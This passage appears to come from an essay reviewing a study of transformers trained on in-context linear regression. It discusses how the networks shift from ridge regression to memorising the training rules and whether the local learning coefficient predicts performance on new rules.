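In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a similar task with a larger network of 2.65 million weights. They trained each network on a fixed set of M rules, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768, and trained one more network on a fresh rule for every sequence. To measure off-distribution performance, they tested all the networks on new random rules.

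A network can solve this task in two natural ways. Ridge regression estimates the rule from the pairs alone and works for new rules. The other method averages the M training rules, weighting each by how well it fits the pairs. This gives the lowest possible loss on the training distribution, but it requires the network to memorize the rules and does badly on new ones.

For M between 16 and 128, the networks first moved toward ridge regression and then toward memorization. Their loss on new rules fell and later rose, with its lowest point at about step 2,570 of 150,000 for M = 16 and about step 14,700 for M = 128. With at least 362 rules, the networks came close to ridge regression and stayed there.

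Carroll and colleagues attribute the reversal to the Bayesian tradeoff between loss and complexity, in which ridge regression is the simpler solution and memorization is the more accurate one. The final LLCs partly support this. The memorizing networks' LLCs rose with M and passed the ridge network's at around the values of M where the reversal first appeared, but they unexpectedly levelled off above M = 32.

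The theory also predicts that the model will eventually memorize for every finite M, but for large M this did not happen within the training run. Carroll and colleagues consider limited capacity, too little training and a loss of the ability to keep learning as possible explanations, but reach no firm conclusion.

They also followed the LLC throughout training. For some of the smaller values of M in the range where the reversal occurred, the LLC spiked at about the time the loss on new rules was lowest. This fits the model changing from a simple general solution to a more complex memorizing one. For larger values in that range, the spike was weaker or absent.

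Later in training, the LLC fell in all the networks. These included networks that had memorized their rules and the one trained on fresh rules, which had not memorized its rules and did best on new rules at the end of training.

Taken with the earlier study, this means that the direction of change in the training LLC doesn't predict off-distribution performance. Performance on new rules worsened around a rise in the LLC in some of these networks, while performance on large inputs worsened during a fall in the network of Hoogland and colleagues. (Carroll and colleagues describe that earlier decline as affecting rules of large magnitude, but the original measurements show it for inputs.)

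The level of the LLC is also a poor guide to how well a network does on new rules. Networks trained on very few rules ended with lower LLCs than the ridge network, and those trained on somewhat more ended with higher ones, but both groups did badly on new rules. The comparison is least certain for the smallest values of M, because some sampling chains at the end of those runs had not settled.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who worry about unwanted simple solutions, cite this study as evidence that training can favor a simple solution before a more accurate one. But in this study the simple solution was the one that generalized, and further training on the same data replaced it. Which solution is better depends on what people want the network to do on new rules, and the coefficient doesn't measure that.

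Both studies used the LLC on training data and ordinary tests on unusual data, so they don't show what a held-out coefficient would have added. The two-weight example suggests two problems. A memorizing network is far from optimal on new rules, so an estimate with correct labels could easily be distorted or negative. If the training samples were scored on new rules instead, the score would depend on how long the chains ran. With the settings of Carroll and colleagues, the spring would eventually let an unconstrained weight move by about 10, but noise moves it by only about 0.45 in their 4,000-step chains.

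The networks' outputs on familiar data were more informative. Throughout training, Carroll and colleagues recorded every network's predictions on sequences from one rule that all the finite training sets included, then applied principal component analysis. The second component separated ridge regression from memorization and followed the loss on new rules. It could do so because the two methods give different predictions even for a familiar rule, especially when the sequence so far has too few pairs to identify the rule.

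Even so, Carroll and colleagues could not rely on the outputs on familiar data alone, because principal component analysis of gradual changes over time can produce meaningless turning points. They trusted the turning points they found only because these matched the measured loss on new rules.
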